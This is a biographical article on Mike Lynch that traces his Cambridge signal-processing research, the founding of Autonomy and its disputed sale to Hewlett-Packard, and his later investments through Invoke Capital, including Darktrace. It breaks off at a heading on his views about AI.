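# Mike Lynch: career from Cambridge signal processing to Autonomy and Invoke Capital

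## Cambridge research and the first companies, 1983–1996

Mike Lynch (1965–2024) was a British engineer and entrepreneur who founded several software companies based on Cambridge research on pattern recognition. Hewlett-Packard bought the largest of them, Autonomy, in 2011 for about $11.1 billion. How much of that success was real is still disputed. In 2022, an English civil court found Lynch liable for fraud over the sale. An American jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2024, ten weeks before he died in the sinking of his family's yacht.

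Most of the detail about Lynch's early years comes from his own recollections in *Mike Lynch OBE* (2017), an interview for Archives of IT, a charity that records the history of British computing. He learned to program at school, first on punched cards and then on a teletype that a maths teacher had connected to Queen Mary College in London. He was also a musician and wanted a digital sampler, which records a sound and plays it back as notes. Samplers cost about £100,000, far more than he earned from his paper round, so he built his own using digital signal processing chips, which do arithmetic on a stream of measurements as it arrives. Somebody heard about the machine and bought the design.

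Lynch entered Christ's College, Cambridge, in 1983 to read natural sciences. He continued to design synthesisers in his room, and the college objected to the solder in the carpet. The hobby led him to the lectures of Peter Rayner, an engineer who had started as an apprentice and become an authority on signal processing. A computer stores a sound as a long list of numbers, and signal processing uses mathematics to change that list, for example to remove a hum or shift a pitch. Lynch recalled that when a student burst in who thought they had overturned the subject overnight, Rayner would listen to the end and then say, "I bet you a pint of beer that's wrong." Rayner became Lynch's doctoral supervisor.

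### The doctoral research

Lynch finished his doctorate in 1990. Starting from the adaptive filter, a standard tool of the field, Lynch, in *Adaptive techniques in signal processing and connectionist models*, built up a more general device that could recognise patterns. An adaptive filter takes n input numbers, for instance the last n samples of a sound, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

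y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

During training the filter also receives the output it should have produced, d. The error is e = d − y, and after each example every weight moves a little in the direction that makes e² smaller. The simplest rule for doing this is least mean squares, or LMS:

new wᵢ = old wᵢ + μ·e·xᵢ

Here μ is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the output is too low, the weights on positive inputs go up, and the weights on the largest inputs change the most.

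The early chapters describe Lynch's improvements to these techniques. He devised an update rule that converges faster than LMS without storing the n × n table of numbers that the quicker "recursive least squares" methods need. He also reworked the notch filter, which cuts out one narrow band of frequencies, so that it could follow a tone as its pitch changed and still cut as deeply.

Lynch then extended LMS from sound to images and applied it to image registration, which means lining up two pictures of the same thing. For example, suppose one row of pixels is a copy of another, moved three pixels to the right. A filter that learns to predict the shifted row from the original will end up with a weight of 1 on the pixel three places to the left and 0 elsewhere, so the position of the large weight gives the shift. Lynch reported significant advantages over the registration methods then in use,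 and then considered the filter as a template matcher.

All these filters are linear, so they can only add up weighted inputs, but many patterns depend on how inputs combine. The seventh chapter deals with that limit. Rayner and Lynch (1989) had already presented the idea in *A new connectionist model based on a non-linear adaptive filter*, at a signal-processing conference in Glasgow. A connectionist model is a neural network, a system that learns by adjusting the weights of connections between simple units.

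The method first expands the inputs x₁ and x₂ into a longer list that includes their products and powers, up to a chosen degree: 1, x₁, x₂, x₁x₂, x₁², x₂² and so on. The expansion follows the Volterra series, a standard way of describing nonlinear systems, and later writers call the result a Volterra network. The output is a weighted sum of the terms on this list, and LMS or a similar rule fits the weights as before.

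XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, is the textbook example of a pattern that a linear filter cannot reproduce.

| x₁ | x₂ | XOR | x₁ + x₂ − 2·x₁·x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A plain weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, cannot reproduce the table. The second row forces w₁ = 1 and the third forces w₂ = 1, so the last row comes out as 2 when it should be 0. Adding a constant does not help, but the single extra term x₁x₂, with a weight of −2, corrects the last row. LMS can learn this weight from the table. If all three weights start at zero, μ is 0.5 and the rows are taken in order, the weights reach 0, 0 and −0.5 after one pass and 0.375, 0.375 and −1 after three. After twenty passes, they are within 0.03 of 1, 1 and −2.

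### What the method gained and what it cost

The output is a curved function of the inputs, but it is still a straight-line function of the weights. The average squared error is therefore a quadratic in the weights. Hussain, in *A New Neural Network Structure for Temporal Signal Processing*, wrote the algebra out for a wider family of networks that includes this one. With F for the list of expanded terms, w for the list of weights and E for an average over the examples:

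E(e²) = E(d²) − 2wᵀE(dF) + wᵀE(FFᵀ)w

This is a parabola with one weight and a bowl with many, so it has no second, shallower hollow where learning could get stuck.

Networks that learn by backpropagation have no such guarantee. They have hidden units between input and output, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. Backpropagation calculates how much each hidden weight contributed to the error. Because the functions are nonlinear, the error surface can have several local minima, and training may end in a poor one.

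Rayner and Lynch showed that their model converges to the global optimum, and in their experiments it converged considerably faster than other researchers had reported for other models. Later that year, in *The properties and implementation of the nonlinear vector space connectionist model*, Lynch and Rayner (1989) put the gain at "several orders of magnitude". They pointed out that the network never needs resetting and can keep adapting while in use. It also worked with random connections, so it might be possible to build it with technology less exact than digital electronics. In *Optical character recognition using a new connectionist model*, Lynch and Rayner (1989) tried the network on a practical task, combining it with a further processing stage to read hand-drawn capital letters regardless of position, size or rotation.

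The procedure is guaranteed to find the best weights only for the terms somebody has chosen. Without x₁x₂, it reliably settles on an output of 0.5 for every row of the XOR table, which is useless. Hussain noted that LMS also slows down when the expanded terms differ greatly in strength or are strongly correlated (when the eigenvalues of E(FFᵀ) are widely spread).

The larger drawback is the number of terms. For n inputs and products up to degree p, there are (n + p)! / (n!·p!) terms. Ten inputs give only 66 terms at degree 2, but a small image of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 inputs, which give 33,153 terms at degree 2 and about 2.9 million at degree 3. Hussain described the growth as exponential in the number of inputs. That is right if the designer keeps every possible product, since n on-off inputs have 2ⁿ of them, but growth is slower when the degree is fixed. Rayner and Lynch had said that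 such a network can form any nonlinear boundary between classes "with sufficient extension", but that extension can require a very large number of terms.

In *Complexity reduction in Volterra connectionist networks using a self-structuring LMS algorithm* (1991), Lynch, Holden and Rayner of the Cambridge group described a version of the least-mean-squares (LMS) algorithm that adjusts a network's structure as it learns while keeping the bowl-shaped error surface. They also argued that, with a suitable arrangement at the output, Volterra networks generally need less computation than backpropagation networks.

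Sean Holden, the second of those three, then examined how many training examples the approach needs. In *Generalization and learning in Volterra and radial basis function networks*, Holden and Rayner (1992) found that, on the bounds available at the time, it needs considerably fewer than a multilayer network with the same number of weights. The two kinds of network seldom have the same number, however. In a doctoral thesis, Holden (1993) argued that networks of this class generally train much faster than multilayer ones, and gave a theoretical explanation of why they can need a relatively large number of weights to do the same work. The extra weights may therefore offset part of the saving in examples.

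Lynch's doctoral work was original and sound, but most researchers took a different approach. Today's neural networks are multilayer and learn by backpropagation, and local minima have proved a smaller obstacle than many people feared in 1989.

### Synthesisers and fingerprints

After his doctorate, Lynch held a research fellowship in adaptive pattern recognition at Cambridge, which let him keep "one foot in and one foot out", as he put it, while he also worked in business. He had set up Lynett Systems in the late 1980s, while still a doctoral student. The company produced audio designs and products, including synthesisers and a sampler for the Atari ST home computer.

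Lynch reportedly arranged a £2,000 loan in a pub, but accounts disagree about whether it funded Lynett Systems or his next company, Cambridge Neurodynamics. He did not mention a loan in his Archives of IT interview, and said that selling synthesiser designs had paid for him to learn more.

Lynch thought music was a poor market because people will make instruments for love. He was selling designs to manufacturers in Japan when he realised that "very similar mathematics" could match fingerprints, and in 1991 he founded Cambridge Neurodynamics to do it. The thesis suggests that the shared mathematics may have been registration and template matching, both of which Lynch had worked on. To compare a print from a crime scene with one on file, a machine has to line up two images and score how well they agree. His remark does not establish that the Volterra network itself ran inside the product.

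By Lynch's account, a murder inquiry at that time might occupy 30 or 40 fingerprint experts for about three weeks, searching the files by hand. The Neurodynamics machine, which again used digital signal processors, took about five minutes. Lynch gave these figures from memory some 25 years later, and gave none for how often the machine found the right print. The company then consisted of Lynch and one programmer, who had left South Africa to avoid national service. Their first customer was a policeman who tested the machine, found that it worked and bought it. He did not mind that the supplier was two people and not IBM. Neurodynamics also built automatic number-plate readers, which Lynch counted among the first in the world.

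### Witness statements and the DRE

The police came back with a different request, for software that would connect similar events across cases. A large investigation produces more witness statements than any one officer can read, so nobody could notice that something similar had happened in another case ten years before. Neurodynamics wrote the program and named it the Dynamic Reasoning Engine, or DRE.

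A witness statement is unstructured data, meaning information that does not sit in the fixed fields of a database. A database can find every car whose "colour" field contains "red", but a statement has no such field, and two witnesses may describe the same event in different words. Emails, reports, recorded speech and video present the same problem. Lynch said he came to see a market well beyond the police because most of the world's information was text, which computers then had very little ability to handle.

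One way to attack the problem is to treat it as a matter of probability, and Autonomy later presented its text matching as an application of Bayesian inference. Bayes' theorem, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. For a subject S and a word W:

P(S given W) = P(W given S) × P(S) / P(W)

This example uses invented numbers and does not describe the DRE's actual code. A police force holds 1,000 statements, of which 20 are about arson. The word "petrol" occurs in 60% of the arson statements and 5% of the others, or 12 and 49 statements respectively. If an officer picks a statement at random and sees "petrol" in it, the probability that it is about arson rises from 2% to 12/61, or about 20%.

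Now suppose the statement also contains "burned", which occurs in half of the arson statements and 2% of the rest. If the two words occur independently within each group, the expected counts fall to 6 and 0.98, and the probability rises to 86%, even if the word "arson" never appears. In practice "petrol" and "burned" tend to appear together, so "burned" is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes, and 86% is too high.

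This is closely linked to the adaptive filter. We can label each arson statement 1 and every other statement 0, set x to 1 when "petrol" occurs and 0 when it doesn't, and fit w₀ + w₁x by least squares to all 1,000 statements. The best fit gives 12/61 for statements with the word and 8/939, just under 1%, for those without it, which are the same probabilities that Bayes' theorem gives. Fitting by squared error to labels of 0 and 1 estimates probabilities, provided the list of terms is rich enough, so the step from Lynch's thesis to the statistics of text was smaller than the change from fingerprints to witness statements suggests.

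Archives of IT, in its written summary of the interview, dates the development of the DRE to 1996. Lynch gave no date for the software, and 1996 is the year Neurodynamics spun it out as a separate business, Autonomy. Two other companies came out of Neurodynamics. Neurascript used character recognition to search business documents, and the German company Dicom bought it in 2004. NCorp searched databases, where information was already organized in fields, while Autonomy handled unstructured information.

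## Building Autonomy and selling it to Hewlett-Packard, 1996–2012

Lynch set up Autonomy in Cambridge in June 1996 with Richard Gaunt, an engineer, and David Tabizel, a technology investor. The company took over the DRE from Neurodynamics and sought customers beyond the police.

Autonomy's first product ran on individual PCs, searched the web for pages on a subject, and showed cartoon dogs on the screen. The interviewer in Salon's *Britain's first software billionaire* (2000) had tried it in 1996, hated the dogs, and waited hours without getting a single new site. Lynch replied that the business took off only when Autonomy moved the software onto servers and big news sites began to appear. A news site could use it to link each story to related ones, and a company could show an employee writing a memo what its archives already held on the subject. By July 2000, Lynch said, search made up less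 than 5% of the business. Most of the work was sorting documents into categories and linking them.

In 2002 Autonomy signed a contract with the US Office of Homeland Security. The deal caught the attention of a prospective customer who was planning a website for emergency workers. The customer's blog post, *Autonomy* (2002), considered the company's software alongside the obvious alternative, a Google search appliance. Google's ranking relied on links between web pages, which works well for public information but poorly for an organisation's internal files, since hardly anyone links to them. Autonomy's talk of Bayes and information theory meant little to the writer, who suggested comparing both products on the same documents.

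### How the software handled a document

Autonomy built the DRE into a larger product, the Intelligent Data Operating Layer, or IDOL. The British firm Micro Focus acquired IDOL from HP's successor in 2017, and the Canadian company OpenText has owned it since buying Micro Focus in January 2023. Manuals from these later owners, Autonomy's own papers and one of Lynch's patents give a fairly clear picture of how IDOL works.

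The software first collects the text. Autonomy's *Technology White Paper* (2008) lists connectors to more than 400 kinds of repository, such as email servers and document stores, and filters for over 1,000 file formats. IDOL then breaks the text into words, drops very common ones such as "the" and reduces the others to their stems, so that "burgled" and "burgling" count as one term. It treats each term as an abstract symbol, and its core matching uses only statistics about where each symbol occurs, without definitions or rules of grammar.

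According to OpenText's *TermGetInfo*, a page of the manual, IDOL stores every term with a weight. Rare terms weigh more, and information content is a good way to see why. If n documents out of N contain a term, the term carries this many bits:

information = log₂(N/n)

In a collection of 1,024 documents, a term found in half of them carries 1 bit of information, because it halves the number of candidate documents. A term found in only one document carries 10 bits, because narrowing 1,024 documents to one takes ten halvings.

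Ron Kolb, Autonomy's director of technology strategy, gave an example to McKinley, in *Automating perception Part 2*, a trade-press comparison of search companies. Somebody says that a room was "dark, very dark, so dark" that they didn't notice the dinosaur in the corner. A program that merely counts words would file this under "dark". Now suppose that 256 of the 1,024 documents contain "dark" and only this one contains "dinosaur". "Dark" carries 2 bits and occurs three times, which makes 6, while "dinosaur" scores 10 on its one appearance. (IDOL's own weights may have followed a different formula.)

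The most heavily weighted terms then represent the whole document. Micro Focus' *TermsPerDoc* gives the default number of terms as 50, and the command described in Micro Focus' *TermGetBest* lists what the manual calls the "conceptually most important terms". In at least this part of the software, a document's concepts are a list of its heavily weighted words.

A program can match two documents by adding up the weights of the terms they share. For example, a memo might contain "report", "turbine" and "cavitation", which occur in 512, 32 and 2 of 1,024 documents and so have weights of 1, 5 and 9 bits. A document that shares "report" and "turbine" with the memo scores 6, while one that shares "report" and "cavitation" scores 10 and ranks higher. If the terms occur independently, adding their bits is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities. Half the documents contain "report" and one in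 512 contains "cavitation", so about one in 1,024 would contain both by chance.

Matching keywords is not enough to find a relevant document that uses different words. Autonomy's 2008 paper used the example of a reader who wants news of tension between Israel and the Palestinians. A search for "Israel" and "Palestine" brings up an article about population figures in 1845 and misses one that mentions only Arafat, Gaza and the West Bank. Each correction to the search rule creates new mistakes. Autonomy instead let the reader set up an "agent", a stored profile of an interest. By Autonomy's account, the software looked for features that tended to occur together in documents relevant to the profile, and the reader could retrain it by pointing out good examples. If those examples often contained "Arafat" and "Gaza", a new article could match on those words alone. IDOL did most of the calculation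 when a document entered the index, so a search by concept took only slightly longer than a search by keyword.

Adding up single words still misses how one word affects another. Lynch used the mathematics of his doctorate to address this in *Algorithm for automatic selection of discriminant term combinations for document categorization*, a patent he first filed in provisional form in January 2000. The word "cat" probably refers to felines, but its meaning changes when "burglar" is also present. Lynch therefore added the combination cat × burglar as a separate term, just as the Volterra network adds x₁x₂ to its list of inputs.

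The old drawback returned too, because a vocabulary of 20,000 words has almost 200 million pairs. The patent describes a way to prune them. If "Creutzfeldt" and "Jakob" always occur together, only the sum of their weights affects the result, so the program can set one weight to zero and drop that term without losing anything. A useful combination can also become a building block, so cat × burglar might later combine with "police". Lynch wrote that many real problems needed only single terms and pairs. The patent is good evidence that ideas from his thesis carried over to text, but it doesn't show how much of this method IDOL customers received.

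### What was new and what was marketing

The central principle, giving rarer terms more weight, predated Autonomy. Karen Spärck Jones, a British computer scientist, proposed it in 1972, and Robertson wrote in *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency* that almost every weighting scheme for text had since incorporated it.

Autonomy presented its own version as an application of the information theory of Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded the field. Robertson, who had once tried to make that connection himself, came to think it weak. In Shannon's theory every word in a message carries information, while a search engine gives weight only to the words in the query and ignores the rest. Robertson found a better justification in probability theory. Let p be the chance that a relevant document contains the term and q the chance that an irrelevant one does. Under some simplifying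 assumptions, the best weight is:

weight = log [ p(1 − q) / ((1 − p)q) ]

If the searcher knows nothing about the relevant documents and sets p at one half, a term found in one document out of 1,024 gets a weight of just under 10 bits. A term found in half the documents gets 0, instead of the 1 that the simpler formula gave it. Robertson described this as a "naive Bayesian" model, so Autonomy had better grounds for citing Bayes than for citing Shannon.

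Some of the company's other claims went too far. In a later technology overview, Autonomy wrote that a user who typed "dog" would also get documents about hounds and walks, because the software understood the idea behind the word. Statistics can link "dog" with "hound" if the two appear among similar words in the customer's documents, but that falls well short of understanding. The 2008 paper described IDOL as "completely language independent" but, in the same passage, credited some of IDOL's performance to stemming and lists of words to ignore, both of which usually have to be adapted to each language. It also dismissed the "vector method", which treats documents as points in space, although Lynch's patent started from the same representation.

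The figures for the size of the market were less credible. Lynch told Salon that the amount of unstructured data in business was doubling every three months, which is a 16-fold increase in a year. The later overview cited the analyst firm Gartner for the claim that it was doubling every month. That would be a 4,096-fold increase in a year, which is not believable.

Researchers elsewhere did take the general approach seriously. In *The Quest for Meaning*, a *Wired* article, Silberman (2000) quoted Susan Dumais, a senior researcher at Microsoft, who pointed out that somebody who types "printer" into a help system probably wants to set one up or repair it. A document about writing driver software is unlikely to help, even if it contains the word 100 times. A Bayesian system can take into account what most people are looking for and pick up relationships between words that keyword matching misses.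 Dumais's remarks concerned Bayesian retrieval in general, not Autonomy's product.

McKinley compared Autonomy's statistics with the linguistic analysis of a rival, Inxight, and with Verity, which combined text search with database fields such as date and size. He advised buyers to choose according to the documents they had, and did not pick a winner. That advice seems right, because Autonomy's principles were sound and mostly standard, and only a trial on the customer's own files, like the one the blogger proposed in 2002, could show whether IDOL was worth its price.

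Unlike IDOL, today's language models turn each word or part of a word into a long list of learned numbers and adjust it to the surrounding text, so "cat" gets different numbers in "cat burglar" than in "cat on a mat" without anyone adding a special term. They learn by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous general collection, and they can write new text. IDOL mainly found, sorted and linked existing documents, using statistics drawn from whatever the customer had indexed. One advantage of IDOL was that an administrator could see which words had produced a match.

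### Growth and acquisitions

Autonomy listed its shares in 1998 on EASDAQ, a European exchange for young companies, at about 30p each. The shares reached £30 at the height of the dot-com boom. The company added a London listing in 2000 and joined the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies on the London exchange, in 2008. By the time HP bought it, Autonomy was reporting revenue of about $900 million a year, a figure HP later disputed.

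Lynch ran the sales force on what he understood to be Oracle's model and dismissed the weakest 5% every quarter or every year (accounts differ). He told Archives of IT that salespeople in the industry earned a fortune while programmers stayed up all night to perfect the product, so he had no qualms about losing those who preferred to play golf. He also said that listening to industry analysts was one of his biggest mistakes. When Gartner declared internet advertising dead, Autonomy abandoned a technology he considered more advanced than Google's.

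Much of the growth came from buying other companies.

| Date | Company | Business | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Verity | Search software for companies | about $500 million |
| July 2007 | Zantaz | Email archives and litigation support | $375 million |
| October 2007 | Meridio | Records management | £20 million |
| January 2009 | Interwoven | Content management | $775 million |
| May 2011 | Iron Mountain Digital | Online backup and document search for lawsuits | $380 million |

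Lynch told Archives of IT that a company with a better product can build a brand slowly or buy a business that already has the customers. He looked to buy the sixth or seventh company in a market, one with many customers and a mediocre product, and put Autonomy's technology into its products. Verity does not fit this description, since Lynch called it Autonomy's big American competitor.

Zantaz, which stored companies' emails, is a better example of the logic. A court may order a company to produce its emails in a lawsuit. If IDOL had indexed the archive, Autonomy could sell the customer everyday search, rules for how long to keep each message and help with litigation, all using the same index. Lynch also saw the purchase as an early move into cloud computing.

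The four largest deals cost about $2 billion in total. They brought in revenue that had little to do with the original software, which made it harder for outsiders to judge how fast that software was selling. Paul Morland, a financial analyst, had questioned the company's claims about its performance since 2009.

### The sale to Hewlett-Packard

Léo Apotheker, a former head of the German software company SAP, became chief executive of HP in November 2010. HP was the world's largest maker of personal computers, which had thin profit margins, and Apotheker wanted to move the company into software and services, where margins are much higher. Autonomy reported high margins and rapid growth, and it had a product for unstructured data. Lynch recalled that HP's chief technology officer had proposed the purchase and had a "brilliant vision" for it.

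On 18 August 2011, HP announced an offer of $42.11 a share for Autonomy and said it might separate its PC business. Press reports put the premium over the market price at about 79%. Lynch later remembered it as 60%, perhaps because he was using a different starting price, and reckoned that buyers of British companies usually paid a premium of about 30%. The total price is normally given as $11.1 billion, roughly twelve times Autonomy's annual revenue, although HP valued the company at about $11.7 billion when the deal closed.

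Investors disliked both the price and the change of direction, and HP's shares fell by about 20% the next day. Critics called the price "absurdly high", and HP's finance chief had disagreed with it, but both companies' boards approved the deal unanimously. HP's directors removed Apotheker on 22 September, less than eleven months after he started, and replaced him with Meg Whitman, who had run eBay. British takeover rules make it hard for a buyer to abandon a firm offer, and HP completed the purchase on 3 October.

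In 2017, Lynch told Archives of IT that he "had no choice" but to sell Autonomy. He said an American board can use "poison pills" to make a hostile takeover very expensive, but a British board has almost no way to block a bid that shareholders want, and Autonomy's shareholders "could not sign fast enough". He was right about the rules, but Autonomy's board had itself recommended that shareholders accept the bid.

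British newspapers usually put Lynch's own proceeds at about £500 million, and American prosecutors later put them at $815 million. The two figures are close at August 2011 exchange rates.

Lynch continued to run Autonomy under HP but left in May 2012, after Autonomy's revenue had dropped significantly in the previous quarter. He blamed HP's management and spoke of "internecine warfare" inside the company. He said the technology chief who had championed the deal left soon after it closed, and the hardware division regained control. In September HP appointed Robert Youngjohns, a former president of Microsoft in North America, to run the business.

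## Invoke Capital, public posts and views on AI

After leaving HP, Lynch founded Invoke Capital in 2012 with other former Autonomy executives, including the finance chief, Sushovan Hussain. Invoke invested in young European technology companies and helped run them. Lynch told Archives of IT in January 2017 that it was easy to raise money after Autonomy and that Invoke had raised a billion dollars.

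Lynch thought a 23-year-old inventor should be "concentrating on the clever bit" while experienced people ran sales and customer support. In Silicon Valley a founder could find ten such people with a few phone calls, but in Britain they were scarce. Invoke backed only a few companies and took an active part in each. It looked for technology with a big advantage over its competitors, a market that could become very large, and founders who were prepared to listen. Lynch said he and his colleagues had already made plenty of mistakes and hoped their entrepreneurs would make "new and exciting" ones.

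These were Invoke's main companies:

| Company | Business | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Darktrace | Cyber security | Listed in London in April 2021; sold to Thoma Bravo in October 2024 |
| Featurespace | Detecting payment fraud | Sold to Visa in December 2024 |
| Luminance | Software that reads contracts | Still private when it raised $75 million in February 2025 |
| Sophia Genetics | Analysing genetic tests, for example for cancer | Listed on Nasdaq in July 2021 |

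Featurespace and Darktrace both had early links with Bill Fitzgerald, a Cambridge statistician whose enthusiasm for Bayesian methods had influenced Lynch during his doctorate. *Mike Lynch*, the obituary in Christ's College Magazine, lists Featurespace among the companies Lynch founded. *Enterprise Tuesday 2014* (2014), the University of Cambridge's notice for a talk he gave that February, describes it as a start-up in which he had invested. This is more accurate, since Featurespace is older than Invoke.

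In 2017, Lynch described Luminance as "replacing lawyers with artificial intelligence for due diligence", the checking of a company's contracts and liabilities before someone buys it. Luminance developed its software with the London law firm Slaughter and May, so the software was also meant to help lawyers.

### How Darktrace's software works

Darktrace started in Cambridge in 2013. Most security software then looked for known attacks by comparing files and network traffic with a list of "signatures", so it couldn't stop a new attack until someone had discovered and analysed it. *Leading Autonomous Cyber AI*, the registration document for Darktrace's 2021 flotation, uses the NotPetya malware to illustrate the damage this delay could cause. On 27 June 2017 NotPetya spread from one location in Ukraine to thousands of organisations within minutes, and the only quick defence was to disconnect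 computers and switch them off.

Darktrace's software instead learns what is normal on each customer's network. It builds a pattern of activity for every user and device, such as when a laptop is in use, which servers it contacts and how much data it sends, and flags departures from that pattern. This is unsupervised learning, because nobody has to label past events as safe or dangerous.

A toy version shows the principle. (The numbers are invented, and Darktrace's own models are more elaborate.) A payroll clerk's laptop uploads about 40 megabytes a day, and a program updates its running average every evening:

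new average = old average + 0.1 × (today's upload − old average)

This is the LMS rule from Lynch's thesis with a single input fixed at 1. The "desired output" is what the laptop did that day. Suppose the program raises an alarm whenever an upload is more than 30 megabytes above the average. An intruder who copies 60 megabytes of salary records will set it off, even if they use a method nobody has seen before.

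A patient intruder can evade this program. If the uploads grow by 1 megabyte a day, the average stays within 10 megabytes of them, so the alarm never sounds, even though the laptop is sending 100 megabytes a day after two months.

False alarms are just as big a problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 devices, and each does something this unusual for innocent reasons once in 1,000 days. That makes 10 false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If there is one real intrusion a month and the program catches it, only one alarm in 301 is genuine.

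Requiring a second sign, such as contact with an unfamiliar server, reduces false alarms. If a device does this innocently on one day in 100, independently of the first sign, there are only 3 false alarms a month. If the real intruder shows both signs, one alarm in four is then genuine. In practice the improvement is smaller because the two signs are linked. An employee who starts a new project may well show both on the same day.

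Darktrace sold a second product, Cyber AI Analyst, to sort and investigate the alarms. A third, Antigena, responded to attacks by restricting a device to its normal behaviour, for example by blocking an unusual upload while other work continued. Customers could let Antigena act on its own or require a person's approval. Waiting for approval gives a fast attack time to spread, but an automatic response to a false alarm can interrupt legitimate work.

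Some outsiders doubted that the technology was as good as the marketing. Darktrace reported that about 74% of its trials in 2020 had found serious vulnerabilities, which other defences had very often missed. That figure is encouraging, but it covers only successful detections. A buyer would also need to know how many alarms were false and what a rival product would have found on the same network.

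The company's estimate of its market, about $40 billion, was harder to take seriously. It multiplied its annual recurring revenue of $236 million by 37.5, as if every company with more than 250 employees outside China and Russia would become a customer. It then doubled the result for sales of its other existing products, raised the total by half for wider use by each customer, and by half again for products it had not yet developed.

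### Lynch's part in Darktrace

Invoke paid £10,000 for shares when Darktrace started and lent it £6.6 million, without interest, between 2013 and 2015. Darktrace repaid the loans after selling shares to institutions in 2016 and 2017. If Invoke really had a billion dollars, it put only about 1% of that into Darktrace, its greatest success. In January 2017 Lynch told Archives of IT that a company once worth a few million was now worth more than 500 million.

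Invoke also gave Darktrace management advice, and many of Darktrace's managers came from Autonomy. They included Poppy Gustafsson, the chief executive when the company floated, Jack Stockdale, the chief technology officer, and Nicole Eagan, who ran strategy. Stephen Chamberlain, a former vice president of finance at Autonomy, joined in 2016. This was how Lynch had said Invoke would work, but it also linked Darktrace to the dispute over Autonomy from the beginning.

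Lynch sat on Darktrace's advisory council from the start and was a non-executive director from 2015 to 2018, but he was never an employee or executive of the company. In March 2021 he moved from the advisory council to a new science and technology council, which was to meet several times a year. He left that post in February 2022, a week after the British government approved his extradition, according to Reuters' *Mike Lynch steps down as Darktrace adviser as he fights extradition* (2022), which cited the *Telegraph*.

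According to Darktrace, Lynch, Hussain and their families together still held 18.55% of its shares in April 2021. Zawya attributed 18% to Lynch and his wife alone.

### The flotation and the doubts about the accounts

Darktrace listed on the London Stock Exchange on 30 April 2021. Latham & Watkins (2021), its legal adviser, gave the price as 250p a share, which valued the company at about £1.7 billion. The offer covered 9.6% of the shares and raised £165.1 million. Verdict reported that £143.4 million of this was to go to the company and £21.7 million to existing owners. The shares rose nearly 40% on the first day (Sithraputhran, 2021). Within months they reached about £10, valuing the company at some £7 billion.

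Darktrace was growing fast but losing money when it floated. Its revenue had risen from $79.4 million in the year to June 2018 to $199.1 million in the year to June 2020, when it made a net loss of $28.7 million. Investors also took on an unusual legal risk. If Lynch and Hussain had put money from the Autonomy sale into Invoke, and a court decided that this money was the proceeds of fraud, prosecutors might argue that Darktrace had handled criminal property. Darktrace's directors considered a successful prosecution unlikely. GlobalCapital's *Governance concerns won't derail Darktrace's IPO* pointed out that none of the largest investment banks took part in the flotation.

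In January 2023 Quintessential Capital Management, a New York hedge fund, published a report alleging possible accounting errors at Darktrace. Most of the contracts in question dated from before the flotation. Quintessential had bet that Darktrace's share price would fall. The shares fell 12% when it disclosed its position and another 8% the next day, to about £2.

The report drew attention to Darktrace's links with Autonomy and to its sales through resellers, which were also an important part of HP's complaint about Autonomy. A reseller buys software to sell on, so a software company can report a sale to a reseller even when no end customer wants the product. About 35% of Darktrace's revenue involved resellers or other partners, and Darktrace had told investors in 2021 that it treated the reseller as the customer when it counted revenue. It said it also made extra checks, such as looking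 for a matching contract with the final user.

Darktrace rejected the allegations and hired the accounting firm EY to review its contracts and financial processes. In July 2023 EY reported a "small number of errors and inconsistencies" but nothing material to the accounts, and Darktrace's shares rose by about a quarter. Although Darktrace chose and paid EY, the firm had inside access to the contracts that Quintessential lacked, so its findings are better evidence on the accounts than Quintessential's. They do not show how well the software works.

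Lynch's influence was shrinking by then. City AM's *Mike Lynch loses Darktrace board seat amid lawsuit controversy* reported that Invoke's stake in Darktrace had dropped below the 10% it needed to appoint a director, and that shareholders had already rejected a representative of Lynch.

In April 2024 the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo offered $5.3 billion (about £4.3 billion) for Darktrace, two and a half times its value at flotation but well below its 2021 peak. Darktrace had become profitable, with net income of $59 million on revenue of $545 million in its 2023 financial year. The sale was completed on 1 October 2024, six weeks after Lynch's death. Gustafsson had stepped down in September, and her successor, Jill Popelka, served for 16 months. Ed Jennings took over in March 2026, when growth was slowing.

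### Honours and public appointments

| Year | Honour or post |
|---|---|
| 2006 | OBE |
| 2007 | Director of the BBC, until 2012 |
| 2008 | Fellow of the Royal Academy of Engineering |
| 2009 | Trustee of NESTA, an endowment for innovation |
| 2010 | Director of Cambridge Enterprise, which commercialises the university's research |
| 2011 | Member of the Council for Science and Technology, until 2018 |
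| 2014 | Fellow of the Royal Society |
| 2014 | Deputy Lieutenant of Suffolk, a largely ceremonial post |

Lynch received the OBE for "services to Enterprise", according to The Gazette, Britain's official public record. In a tribute quoted in City AM's *Tributes paid to Mike Lynch after tech mogul's death*, the BBC's director-general, Tim Davie, gave the dates of Lynch's time on the BBC's board and credited him with a key role in speeding up its move to digital services. The Royal Academy of Engineering confirmed in the same article that Lynch was a fellow, and the British Library paid tribute to him as a former board member. WiredGov reported his appointment to NESTA, and Cambridge Enterprise itself announced his appointment there.

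Lynch's main government role was on the Council for Science and Technology. Prime Minister David Cameron appointed him as one of 11 new members in June 2011, two months before HP's offer for Autonomy. According to the UK government's *Members appointed to the Council for Science and Technology*, the council was the government's top advisory body on science and technology policy and reported directly to the prime minister. It advised on medium- and long-term issues in research, education and innovation, and on how public services could use science better. Members normally received only their expenses.

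He resigned from the council with immediate effect after American prosecutors indicted him in November 2018, as Accounting Today's *Ex-Autonomy CEO Lynch resigns government role after U.S. fraud charge* reported. Business Insider reported that he also gave up his advisory roles at the Royal Society. The Royal Society's *Dr Michael Lynch OBE FREng FRS* lists two committee posts that had already ended, in 2016 and 2017. His last, on a committee advising on candidates for general and honorary fellowship, ended in December 2018, but he remained a Fellow until he died.

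Lynch left Darktrace's board after the indictment and Sophia Genetics' board at the end of the year. Sophia told Business Insider that his departure was unrelated to the charges. He kept his seats at Luminance and Featurespace, then left Luminance in early 2022, according to Computing's *Mike Lynch resigns as Darktrace advisor as he resists US extradition*.

### What Lynch said about AI

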